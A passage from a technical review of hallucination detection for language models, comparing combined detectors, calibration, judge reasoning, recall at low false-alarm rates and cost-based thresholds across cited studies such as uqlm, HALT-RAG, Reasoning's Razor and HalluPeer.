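Combining token-probability scores with each other adds almost nothing, because they all summarize the same list of numbers. Combinations of text-only scores, on average, only equal the best single detector from the full set. Chauhan and colleagues describe these combinations as nearly as effective as the full set because they beat the best text-only detector in 19 of 20 cases, but that detector is a weaker baseline. The text-only combination fell furthest behind the best single detector for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder math set, at 0.79 against 0.90.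 That detector used the probability the model gave to the word "True" when judging its own answer, which isn't available from text alone.

Adding signals did not always help. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, the text-only combination scored 0.86 and the full one 0.82. The reported single-detector scores for this case are also slightly inconsistent. The best text-only detector scored 0.828, but the best detector overall scored 0.818, even though the full set includes the text-only scores. Differences of about 0.01 between these rows therefore mean little.

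Some of the larger gains also depend on few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 93% of the questions in the easier math set correctly, so its gain of 0.06 there depends on about 70 wrong answers. Chauhan and colleagues repeated each experiment with 25 random splits, but every split reuses the same questions, so the narrow confidence intervals don't show how much the results would change with new questions. The labels seem reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers, and in a sample of 400 its grades matched one human annotator's 99% of the time and another's 96% of the time.

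### Labels, calibration and new questions

A separate study by Bakman and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for linear combinations with about 100 labelled answers, according to Chauhan and colleagues. This supports the finding that simple combiners often need only 100 to 200. The outside support is useful because the two studies that are built on the uqlm toolkit both come from the CVS Health team that develops it.

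The combining method matters more for calibration than for ranking. The best combination in each case had a calibration error of at most 0.06, but some methods had much larger errors. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 31% of the time. The weighted average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83 there, but the weighted average had a calibration error of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for logistic regression. Logistic regression learns how often answers with given scores are wrong. A weighted average doesn't, so if most of the confidence scores are too high, their average is too. A developer who wants to read the output as a probability should use logistic regression or a random forest, or recalibrate the weighted average on labelled answers.

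The penalty on large weights matters for logistic regression here because several consistency detectors use the same ten extra answers and produce nearly identical scores. Chauhan and colleagues chose among 18 penalty settings by cross-validation.

A trained combiner also has to work on questions that differ from its training set. Chauhan and colleagues trained combiners on one dataset and tested them on another of the same type, such as a second math dataset. The best combination still beat the best single detector in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. In 13 cases it did as well as a combiner trained on the target dataset.

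They did not test transfer to another domain or another model, although an operator faces a new model at every upgrade, which changes what the scores mean. Token probabilities, for example, were much more informative for the GPT models than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator should therefore label answers from a new model and check the combiner on them before relying on it.

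### Entropy and a learned correctness score

Consistency scores can't detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, a weakness that AUROC partly hides. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives the same answer in every sample for 600 of them, but 90 of those answers are wrong. All 600 have a semantic entropy of zero, so no entropy threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Even a system that answers only when entropy is zero will be wrong 15% of the time. To do better, it needs another score that can rank these 600 answers. If a probe lets the system withhold 200 of them, including 60 of the wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining 400 falls to 7.5%.

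Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested such a combination. They trained a probe to predict whether an answer will be correct from the model's activations just before it starts answering. They then used logistic regression to combine the probe's output with one of three entropy-type scores, including semantic entropy from ten samples. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models.

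| Question set | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| BioASQ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| MedicalQA | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Combining the probe with semantic entropy, the strongest of the entropy scores, did not consistently improve AUROC over semantic entropy alone in the detailed results of Phillips and colleagues, although they write that the combination consistently improved on the entropy-only scores. The average gain was small on TriviaQA, and the combination did slightly worse than semantic entropy alone on both medical sets. It beat the better of its two inputs in only five of the 12 pairs of model and question set. Adding the probe to the weaker entropy scores clearly improved AUROC, but the probe alone provided most of the gain. On TriviaQA, for instance, the average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.65,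 the probe 0.80 and the two together 0.81.

The training method probably explains part of this. Phillips and colleagues trained the combiner on the same answers as the probe. A probe is usually more accurate on its training answers than on new ones, so the combiner learns to give it too much weight. They call the resulting bias mild, but it could be large where the probe is weak. For Ministral 8B on MedicalQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77, the probe 0.57 and the combination only 0.63. The usual remedy is to train the combiner on probe scores for held-out answers. But with only 150 test questions per set, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

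In the same study, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.79 for Ministral 8B on BioASQ, but it still helped at low error targets. When Phillips and colleagues set thresholds for error rates of 15% or less, a system using semantic entropy alone could meet them only by refusing nearly every question. With the combination, it could answer a useful share, and the actual error rate was closer to the target. This is probably because, as in the example, the probe separates answers that all have the same low entropy, which are the ones a cautious system accepts. Averaged over targets from 5% to 30%, however, the combination came closer to the target than semantic entropy in only five of the 12 pairs.

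On MedicalQA the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, and neither score was reliable enough to select a safe subset. For Gemma 3 4B, the combination yielded no threshold that let the system answer any questions within the targets. A hospital whose model is this weak on its own questions needs a better model or source documents before a better detector.

### Many probes on one model

A combined detector can also consist of many probes trained on different parts of the same model. For models that answer questions about images, Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, trained one logistic regression for each layer's hidden state and one for each attention head, a component that controls how the model draws on earlier parts of its input. They kept the 10 best hidden-state probes and the 30 best attention probes, then selected up to ten of these, one at a time, by how much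 each raised AUROC. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on the selected probes' outputs.

The experiments compared three versions with earlier probes on three models and two datasets. CRAG-MM has 3,874 image questions, and MMMU-Pro has 1,730, which are normally multiple-choice but here required free-text answers. The table shows AUROC. The strongest earlier method in every case was MHAD, which joins several internal signals into one input for a single classifier.

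| Dataset and model | Best version of MHAD | Hidden-state probes | Hidden-state and attention probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.850 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.867 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.889 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.822 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

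The best version beats MHAD in five of six cases, mostly by about 0.01, although results varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between repeated runs. Combining hidden-state and attention probes, which should help most if they carry different information, beats MHAD in only two cases. On MMMU-Pro, the combination does worse than the hidden-state probes alone for all three models. The selection step could have ignored the attention probes, so the problem is probably that there was too little data to choose probes well. Miyazato and colleagues divided a validation set of about 173 questions between ranking the probes and selecting the final ones. With 40 candidates and so few questions, some probes will look useful by luck.

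Miyazato and colleagues also report that the ensemble beat detectors based on a single internal representation. But all these probes take their signals from the same model while it produces one answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether adding a judge or a source check would help.

### Answers that rest on a document

For grounded answers, *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines two entailment models with simple text features. Both models compare the answer with the source in blocks of 320 tokens. A linear classifier then computes a score from the average and highest of the resulting probabilities, the lengths of the texts, and two measures of how many words they share. A calibration step converts the score into a probability.

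Goswami and Kurra tested the system on HaluEval, which covers question answering, summarization and dialogue. They treated hallucinations as the positive class and, for each task, chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with at least 70% precision. The reported accuracy implies that half of the test answers contained a hallucination, and the last two columns are calculated from that share.

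| Task | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of answers contained a hallucination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Question answering | 98% | 97% | 2% | 76% |
| Summarization | 71% | 85% | 34% | 12% |
| Dialogue | 71% | 78% | 32% | 11% |

The detector flags a third of the summaries that contain no hallucinations. Its threshold was chosen to keep precision above 70%, but that precision holds only for the mix of answers in the benchmark. If only one summary in 20 contained a hallucination, about seven of every eight flags would be false.

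The question-answering result looks far better, but it may not carry over to real systems. In HaluEval, a language model wrote the false answers on purpose, while the correct answers come from an existing question set and are often just a name or a date. A classifier given the answer's length could use this difference to tell them apart without checking the facts. Goswami and Kurra attribute the high score to the short, self-contained answers, but did not test the question-answering detector without its length features.

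The summarization detector was tested with some components removed. Its F1 was 0.768 with both entailment models and 0.750 with only one of them, DeBERTa. The second model raised recall from 82.0% to 84.4% and precision from 69.1% to 70.5%. Per 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 sound summaries, that is about 24 more hallucinations caught and 13 fewer false alarms, a modest improvement for twice the entailment computation. The paper doesn't report results with RoBERTa as the only entailment model, so DeBERTa may not have been the best single choice. The word-overlap and length features, which take almost no computation, added nearly as much as the second model, raising F1 from 0.755 to 0.768.

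Goswami and Kurra also let the detector abstain on the roughly 10% of answers where it was least certain. Precision rose from 71% to 80% for summaries and from 71% to 78% for dialogue, while F1 barely changed. But the reported precision and F1 imply that recall among the remaining answers fell from 85% to 77% for summaries and from 78% to 67% for dialogue. This makes abstention a poor choice for high-stakes use unless a person checks the answers the detector skipped, as Goswami and Kurra recommend.

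Other grounded systems combine similar signals. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) averages three measures of how well the documents support an answer, with equal weights: the similarity between the answer and the closest document, the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence, and the share of words with no close match in the documents. *RAL2M* (2026) combines only language-model judges, which decide whether a response retrieved by its service system fits the user's query. Ensembles of these judges generally did better than single models. Having the models debate reduced hallucinations to about 1%, but the system then rejected so many suitable responses that it was hardly usable.

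There is very little evidence for combining consistency, faithfulness and judge scores in one ensemble. The uqlm studies include consistency detectors and judges but no check against a document, while the grounded systems check the document or use judges but leave out consistency. None of them measures how much each type of score adds to the other two.

The closest result comes from DROP, a reading-comprehension set whose questions are about a supplied passage. Chauhan and colleagues combined consistency, token probabilities and the model's judgment of its own answer. The best combination averaged an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.69 for the best single detector, a larger gain than on most closed-book sets. Adding a faithfulness score might help further, because it would compare the answer with the passage directly, but it might also make the other scores unnecessary. Developers can test this on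 their own labelled answers by training the combiner with and without each type of score.

### Whether one strong judge is enough

There is a good argument for using a single strong judge instead. Language models improve quickly, and better models tend to be better judges. Bouchard and Chauhan found that the more accurately a model answers a dataset's questions, the more accurately it judges other models' answers to them. GPT-4o, the most accurate of their four models on all six datasets, was the best judge in 19 of 24 AUROC comparisons. A judge also needs only one call per answer and can use a source document if there is one. If a judge's AUROC is already 0.95, combining it with other detectors can add at most 0.05.

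Bouchard and Chauhan's results are evidence against dropping the other detectors, at least for judges of that generation. A judge was the best single detector in eight cases, and the weighted average beat it in seven of them. The exception was Gemini 1.0 Pro on CSQA, where GPT-4o alone scored highest, at 0.87. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and it had to give its rating as a number without any explanation. A current model that can reason before answering should do better, so these results probably overstate how much other signals would add today.

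The results with newer models are mixed. Chauhan and colleagues found the largest gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model they tested, with an average of 0.05 on the short-answer sets. This suggests that combining detectors can still help as models improve. But the only judge in that study was the model that had written the answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's self-evaluation had an AUROC of only 0.57 on DROP and 0.69 on HotpotQA. Combining might have added much less to a strong outside judge.

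*DECK* used a recent outside judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which missed many answers that Gemini-2.5-Flash had invented and that changed when the question was repeated. A consistency detector, which needs no knowledge of the subject, caught these errors. A second signal should help most on closed-book questions like these, which are so obscure that even a strong judge lacks reliable knowledge of the answer. But adding detectors to the judge did not help on questions with no known answer.

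When answers are grounded in supplied evidence, a judge can read that evidence and depends less on its memory, so consistency may add less. Chandler and colleagues' results on summaries point the same way, although they combined only prompts to the same model. Their combination of five GPT-4-Turbo prompts clearly beat the best single prompt on only one of four datasets. Adding weaker judges to a strong one has even less support, since the best single judge in Kohli's panel matched or beat the majority vote of all nine.

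A strong judge is therefore the right baseline for any new ensemble, and other detectors are worth adding only if they catch hallucinations the judge misses. If the answering model is already the best available, there is no stronger model to judge it. A different model of similar strength can still help, but it may make some of the same mistakes.

### What the gain costs

The extra computation a combination needs depends on what is already running. The table lists it for each answer with ten samples, following the formulas of Chauhan and colleagues.

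| Score | Extra calls to a language model | Comparisons between texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| The model's judgment of its own answer | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency, short answers | 10 | 10 to 55 |
| Consistency, long answers | 31 | 10 for each distinct claim |

Checking a long answer takes 31 calls, 21 of which split the texts into claims and merge the duplicates. An answer with 32 claims then needs at least 320 entailment checks, and if the ensemble includes self-evaluation, the model also has to judge each claim separately. The samples can run in parallel, so the user may not wait ten times as long, but the operator still pays for the computation.

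If a system already uses a consistency detector, adding token probabilities and one self-evaluation takes little extra work, so the combination is easy to justify. Moving from one judge call to a full ensemble takes much more. In Chauhan and colleagues' short-answer tests, the best single detector had an average AUROC of 0.79, and the best combination had 0.82. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers contain a hallucination, that the threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 10% (90 false alarms), and that the scores of both classes follow bell curves of the same width. The single detector would then catch 44 hallucinations, and the combination would catch 50. The system would have to generate 10,000 extra answers to catch those six additional hallucinations, or about 1,700 for each one.

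With the smaller gain from using logistic regression everywhere, the combined detector would catch only three or four more errors. Combining detectors would be a waste for a trivia app, but it could be well worthwhile for drug doses, where each answer is short and one missed error can injure a patient.

Sampling fewer extra answers takes less compute but lowers accuracy. For GPT-4o's answers on CSQA, the AUROC of Bouchard and Chauhan's consistency detectors was 0.54–0.57 with one extra answer and 0.75–0.80 with 15. Each additional sample usually helped less than the one before, so an operator can use labelled answers to find the point where more samples add too little to be worthwhile.

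Combining token probabilities with one judge call per answer would avoid the need to generate repeated answers. Because the two signals come from different sources, this pairing could keep part of the gain with about a tenth of the compute for generation. Chauhan and colleagues tested token probabilities alone, text-only scores, and all the signals together, but not this pairing.

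## Recall when false alarms must be rare

The estimate that a combination catches six extra hallucinations per 1,000 answers assumes that 10% of sound answers are falsely flagged. That rate is too high for many systems, because a system that blocks flagged answers would withhold a tenth of its sound ones. Developers then have to raise the threshold, and recall can fall sharply before precision becomes acceptable.

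### How prevalence changes precision

Suppose a share π of N answers contain a hallucination, and a detector has a recall of r and a false-alarm rate of f. It correctly flags πrN answers and wrongly flags (1 − π)fN. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Precision depends on the prevalence of hallucinations but not on the number of answers, so a published precision, like that of Goswami and Kurra's detector, doesn't apply at a different prevalence.

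*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) describes a detector built from the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The researchers used 50 questions to compute the average difference between the model's hidden states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lie in that direction. The test used 500 science questions with four options each and treated every option as a separate answer, so three answers in four were wrong. At one threshold, the detector had a recall of 56.9%, a false-alarm rate of 29.7% and a precision of 85.2%. The table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to other proportions of wrong answers.

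| Prevalence | Correct flags per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 427 | 74 | 85% |
| 25% | 142 | 223 | 39% |
| 5% | 28 | 282 | 9% |
| 1% | 6 | 294 | 2% |

When 5% of answers are wrong, ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. The 85% precision in the test is only ten points above the 75% that flagging every answer would have given. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the high precision to the share of wrong answers in the test. They calculated the error rates from bell curves fitted to the scores instead of counting flags. Three of the five thresholds in their published table don't match those curves, but the one used here does.

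Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-alarm rate that a target precision p allows:

f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

If 5% of answers are wrong and the detector's recall is 56.9%, half its flags are right at a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, and four in five are right at 0.75%. But a stricter threshold lowers recall as well as false alarms. According to the fitted curves, at a false-alarm rate of 1% this detector would catch only about 5% of wrong answers, and its precision would be 22% at the same prevalence.

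### What AUROC leaves out

Such a low recall is hard to predict from the detector's AUROC of 0.69. AUROC averages recall over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to it. A detector could miss every hallucination at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more useful measure when false alarms must be rare. For a 1% rate, a developer finds the threshold that only 1% of sound answers exceed, then calculates the share of hallucinations above it. The table shows the recall to expect if the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width.

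| AUROC | Recall at 10% false alarms | Recall at 1% false alarms | Precision at 1% false alarms and 5% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 29% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 81% |

An AUROC of 0.90 would be very good in most of the comparisons described so far, but under these assumptions a detector with that score misses 70% of hallucinations at a 1% false-alarm rate. Combining detectors also adds less recall when false alarms must be rare. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best combination in Chauhan and colleagues' short-answer tests raises recall by six points at a 10% false-alarm rate, but by only three points, from 12% to 15%, at a 1% rate.

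Real scores rarely follow bell curves closely, especially at the extremes, where a strict threshold lies. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore have very different recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a developer has to measure recall at that rate directly. This takes many sound answers, because a 1% rate among 100 of them is a single false alarm. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 sound answers.

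### False alarms in long answers

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one claim can be high for a whole answer. If a detector checks n sound claims, wrongly flags each with probability f, and makes these errors independently, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For answers with 32 sound claims, about the average length in Chauhan and colleagues' long-form tests, a false-alarm rate of 1% per claim means that 28% of answers get at least one false flag. At a rate of 5% per claim, 81% do. To keep false flags to 5% of such answers, the rate per claim must be 0.16%.

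Errors on claims in the same answer probably aren't independent. A detector that does poorly on one source document may wrongly flag several claims that rest on it. If errors have a correlation of 0.1, the beta-distribution model from the discussion of majority votes predicts at least one false flag in 13% of the 32-claim answers, compared with 28% if errors are independent. The average is still 0.32 false flags per answer, so a reviewer who checks each flagged claim has just as much work.

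Some answers contain even more claims. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, gave the open model Gemma-3-12B prompts designed to produce detailed answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted about 65 checkable claims per answer and looked them up on the web. It found support for about 42, marked 15 as unsupported and could not settle the other 8. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, an answer with 42 of them has a 34% chance of at least one false flag. At 5%, the chance is 88%.

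Prasad and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations to find unsupported claims. The probe that classified claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, a second probe had to locate the claims first, and further training had changed the model. Under those conditions, at a threshold set in advance, the system had 88% precision and 61% recall. With about 15 unsupported claims per answer, it would raise roughly nine correct flags and one false one.

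A developer who upgrades to a better model should expect the same detector's precision to fall, even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose the new model produces 42 sound claims and only one unsupported claim per answer. The detector would still raise about one false alarm per answer but would catch the unsupported claim only 61% of the time, so about two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Marking individual claims instead of blocking the answer limits the harm from false alarms, because the user still receives the other claims.

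### Reasoning before the verdict

Judges often do better if they reason before giving a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, tested whether this still holds when false alarms must be rare. They studied the detection of unsafe text as well as hallucinations in grounded answers. For hallucinations, they compared ten models with and without reasoning:

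- five general models: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion
- three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model
- two Llama models fine-tuned to detect hallucinations, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B

The test data came from HaluBench, a collection of six grounded datasets. HaluEval is the largest. The others are DROP (questions that often require counting or arithmetic), PubMedQA (biomedical research), CovidQA (articles on Covid-19), FinanceBench (company filings) and RAGTruth. Each judge received a question, a source text and an answer, and had to reply "PASS" or "FAIL". The risk score was the probability the judge assigned to "FAIL". In the reasoning condition, the judge wrote out its reasoning before the program read this probability.

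The table shows results for Lynx-8B. The first two columns of numbers use the default threshold of 0.5 with reasoning. The last two use a stricter threshold, set separately for each dataset so that at most 1% of its sound answers cause false alarms.

| Dataset | False-alarm rate, default | Recall, default | Recall at 1%, with reasoning | Recall at 1%, without reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
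| CovidQA | 4.2% | 95.6% | 57.4% | 68.8% |
| HaluEval | 15.0% | 83.4% | 43.5% | 55.6% |
| PubMedQA | 11.6% | 85.0% | 20.6% | 28.0% |
| RAGTruth | 12.2% | 75.6% | 6.9% | 30.6% |
| FinanceBench | 36.2% | 76.0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| DROP | 45.0% | 76.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Average, weighted by size | 17.3% | 82.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |

With reasoning, using a stricter threshold to reduce the false-alarm rate from 17.3% to 1% lowers average recall from 82.9% to 35.4%. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained a hallucination, the default threshold would catch 41 of them and raise 164 false alarms, while the strict threshold would catch 18 and raise about 10. Without reasoning, the strict threshold would catch 23.

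RAGTruth shows the problem most clearly. The reported rates imply that 160 of its 900 answers contain a hallucination. At the default threshold with reasoning, Lynx-8B catches 121 of them and raises 90 false alarms, a precision of 57%. At the strict threshold, it catches 11 and raises up to 7 false alarms, so precision is only about 61%. Without reasoning, it catches 49, also with up to 7 false alarms, a precision of about 88%.

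At a false-alarm rate of 1%, all ten models had higher average recall without reasoning. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-32B (51% without reasoning, 33% with it) and about one point for K2-Think. Reasoning gave higher recall for five models at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and for eight at 15%. For seven models, reasoning raised AUROC but lowered recall at the 1% rate, so a developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse mode for uses where false alarms must be rare.

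HaluEval supplies most of the test answers, so the averages overstate how widely reasoning lowers recall. If each dataset counts equally, QwQ-32B has a recall of 29% with reasoning and 30% without, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 has about 30% either way. Lynx-8B still has lower recall with reasoning, at 23% compared with 32% without.

Reasoning helped on some datasets. On CovidQA, it raised recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 27% to 71% for QwQ-32B, from 44% to 80% for K2-Think and from 36% to 79% for the distilled DeepSeek-R1. Chegini and colleagues attribute QwQ-32B's result to its low false-alarm rate on this dataset, which was 2.4% at the default threshold. On FinanceBench, reasoning made little difference to QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, but raised it from 19% to 53% at 5% and from 30% to 92% at 15%. Checking an answer against a company's accounts often takes a calculation,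 which is hard to do in a single step. A financial firm that could accept a 5% false-alarm rate should therefore use QwQ-32B with reasoning.

A threshold that works on one kind of document may not work on another. At the default threshold with reasoning, QwQ-32B's false-alarm rate ranged from 2.4% on CovidQA to 31.2% on DROP. The study set the strict thresholds separately for each dataset, using the labels of the test answers. An operator has to set them in advance and will probably get somewhat worse results.

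### Why the scores move to the extremes

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, its score comes from the probability of the verdict word that follows its conclusion. If the reasoning ends with "the document does not mention this figure", "FAIL" is almost certain to come next, even if the document does mention it. The score then mostly measures whether the verdict fits the reasoning, and much less whether the reasoning is right.

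Chegini and colleagues found that when a safety detector fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B used reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores. A strict threshold can remove a false alarm that scores 0.6 while keeping a correct flag that scores 0.95, but it can't separate the two if both score 0.999.

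They also stopped the reasoning after each word and measured the probability of a flag. For one harmless message, the probability of flagging it as unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability also rose for false alarms in both safety and hallucination detection. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of scores, because the researchers selected cases in which the judge ended up wrongly raising a flag, so the probability had to be high by the end, whatever reasoning does on average.

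If all flagged answers had the same score, an operator could reduce false alarms only by dropping flags at random, and recall would fall in proportion. On RAGTruth, reducing Lynx-8B's false-alarm rate from 12.2% to 1% this way would leave a recall of 6.2%. Its actual recall at 1% was 6.9%, so the extreme scores barely distinguished correct flags from false ones. On HaluEval, random dropping would leave 5.6%, but actual recall was 43.5%. Extreme scores can therefore rank answers well on some datasets but not others, and a developer needs to check this on data similar to their own.

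### Stated confidence at strict thresholds

Stated confidence is the usual substitute when token probabilities aren't available, but models tend to use only a few round values, which can make a strict threshold impossible to set. For example, if a judge model gives its highest risk rating to 30 of 1,000 answers without hallucinations, flagging only the answers with that rating still produces a false-alarm rate of 3%. If the limit is 1%, the only option is to flag nothing, so recall is zero even if most hallucinations also received the highest rating.

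This happened often when Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for QwQ-32B on nine safety datasets. Without reasoning, average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 31% with token probabilities and 10% with stated confidence. Stated confidence had zero recall on five datasets, including XSTest, where token probabilities reached 95%. The two scores still ranked the examples similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, so a developer who looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

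With reasoning, the gap nearly disappeared, with token probabilities reaching 17% and stated confidence 16%. The published comparison covers only safety data, but the same problem would affect any hallucination judge that gives many sound answers its highest rating. Averaging the coarse rating with a finer score, such as a consistency score based on entailment probabilities, would break the ties between those answers. Whether this improves recall depends on how well the second score ranks the tied answers.

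### Averaging the two modes

Because reasoning helps on some datasets and hurts on others, Chegini and colleagues also averaged the scores from the modes with and without reasoning, weighting them equally. For QwQ-32B on CovidQA, recall at 1% was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% using the averaged scores. They report that averaging matched or beat the better mode across the hallucination datasets in both accuracy and recall at 1%.

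Averaging works here for the same reason that requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, which is that a sound answer gets a very high average only if both modes give it a high score. If a sound answer scores 0.999 with reasoning but 0.3 in the direct verdict, its average is about 0.65, below that of a hallucination that scores 0.95 in both modes. Both scores come from the same model and prompt material, so even closely related detectors can complement each other at a strict threshold.

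Averaging helped less on safety data. The average had higher recall at 1% than the mode without reasoning for three of five general models, but by at most about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-32B, its recall was lower, at 33% compared with 36%. The gain on CovidQA is therefore unusually large. Testing the average takes little extra computation if the judge already reasons, because the direct verdict adds only one short call.

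Changing the prompt also partly fixed the problem. The researchers told the safety judges to flag a text only if they were at least a given percentage certain it was unsafe. On ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot, asking for 90% certainty raised the recall of QwQ-32B with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% at a 1% false-positive rate. Judges without reasoning still did better overall.

### A strong judge on real peer reviews

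The models in the Apple study are small or old by current standards. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) includes a more capable judge in a test with few hallucinations. Its benchmark covers false claims in reviews of scientific papers, such as criticism of a confidence threshold of 0.5 when the paper used 0.2. A detector has to check each review against a long technical paper and ignore matters of opinion.

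Most of the benchmark consists of reviews that a language model added errors to. For a more realistic test, two experts read 1,161 real reviews from the 2024 NeurIPS conference alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. People wrote these reviews, so the test measures how well detectors find unsupported claims, but not how well they find the particular errors that language models make.

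The table uses the published counts. Fine-tuned detectors trained only on reviews with inserted errors, from a different conference.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 sound reviews | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 (85%) | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 (100%) | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 (80%) | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
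| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 (100%) | 376 (33.0%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 (95%) | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 (70%) | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had high recall with very few false alarms, and none of the detectors in the Apple study came close to that on average. The result suggests that strict thresholds don't always cause a sharp loss of recall, and that using a stronger judge may help more than adjusting a weak one. However, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

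The recall estimates are also imprecise because the test included only 20 hallucinations. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 62% to 97% for Claude and 83% to 100% for the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B. The two detectors differ on only three hallucinations. If they were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that all three differences favored the same detector, so the test can't establish which has the higher recall. The difference in false alarms is clear because it is based on 1,141 sound reviews. Claude's false-alarm rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.8%, and the fine-tuned model's is probably between 20% and 25%. Claude's precision is based on only 20 flags and has the same 62% to 97% interval as its recall.

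The experts may also have missed some hallucinations, so a few of the flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. A separate check suggests that the fine-tuned model's precision would still be low after correcting for this. Lin and colleagues ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 reviews and had experts inspect 200 of the flagged passages. Only 11 were real hallucinations, a precision of 5.5%.

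The fine-tuned model, Qwen3-32B, had done far better on the benchmark. When trained on the same conference and tested on NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, it had a precision of 87% and a recall of 85%. Half of those test reviews contained an error, so these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 13%. At the real prevalence of 1.7%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 10%. The lower prevalence therefore explains most of the fall in precision from 87% to 7%, and the higher false-alarm rate on real reviews explains the rest.

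The fine-tuned model could still be useful as a first filter, as Lin and colleagues suggest. It flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, including all 20 hallucinations. If Claude had checked only those 272, it would have caught the same 17 hallucinations with at most three false alarms, and the system would have made 77% fewer calls to the larger model. To find the other three hallucinations, a person would have had to read about 250 more of the flagged reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each missed hallucination would cause.

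## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

Once an operator has estimated how much a missed hallucination costs compared with a false alarm, the threshold follows from a short calculation.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector gives an answer a calibrated probability p of containing a hallucination. Flagging the answer causes a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Letting it through has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Flagging is cheaper when

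p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Flag when the risk exceeds |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.091 |
| 50 | 0.020 |

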